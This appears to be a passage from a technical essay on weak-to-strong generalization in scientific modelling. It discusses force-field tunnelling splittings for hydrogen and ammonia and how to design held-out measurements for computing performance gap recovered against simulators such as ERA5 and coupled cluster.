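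Along the hydrogen's path, the force field's average error against coupled cluster was 0.14 kcal/mol, while the three training functionals were off by 0.46 to 0.84. This is a kind of weak-to-strong generalization, though the chemists supplied the relation between the functionals and the two better energies. The force field gave a tunnelling splitting of 29.8 cm⁻¹, while the value measured in the laboratory is 21.6. A force field fitted to coupled cluster with a larger basis gave 25.3, which is also too high, so some of the error must come from the approximate theory of tunnelling and some probably from the small basis. Dral and colleagues had more success with ammonia. Combining the network's predictions for several methods gave a splitting of 0.754 cm⁻¹, which is closer to the measured 0.793 than the 0.669 from the network's version of the best training method.

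Measurements for this test have to stay out of the training data, the tuning and, as far as possible, the simulator. A station whose readings went into ERA5 is not fully withheld from a model trained on ERA5. The experimenter doesn't need to measure every case, because PGR depends only on differences in accuracy. Cases where supervisor, student and ceiling all give the same answer, right or wrong, cancel out. In the example, that leaves 325 of the 1,000 cases, and measuring a random sample of those is enough. The 100 cases where student and ceiling disagree are the most informative. If 20 of them are measured and the student is right on all 20, the simulator is clearly at fault there, much as station reports settled whether GraphCast or ERA5 was right over Ethiopia.

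Where measurements are too few for that, experimenters can choose cases within the range where others have tested the simulator. The cases should be hard for the student or the supervisor but not for the simulator. Chain length is a fairly safe choice in chemistry, because coupled cluster and diffusion Monte Carlo agreed on a pair of long hydrocarbon chains. Stacks of flat carbon rings would be a poor choice because the two methods disagree on them, so a low PGR could simply reflect different errors in the student's predictions and the labels. Scoring the same student against both methods would at least show how much the PGR depends on which method supplies the labels.
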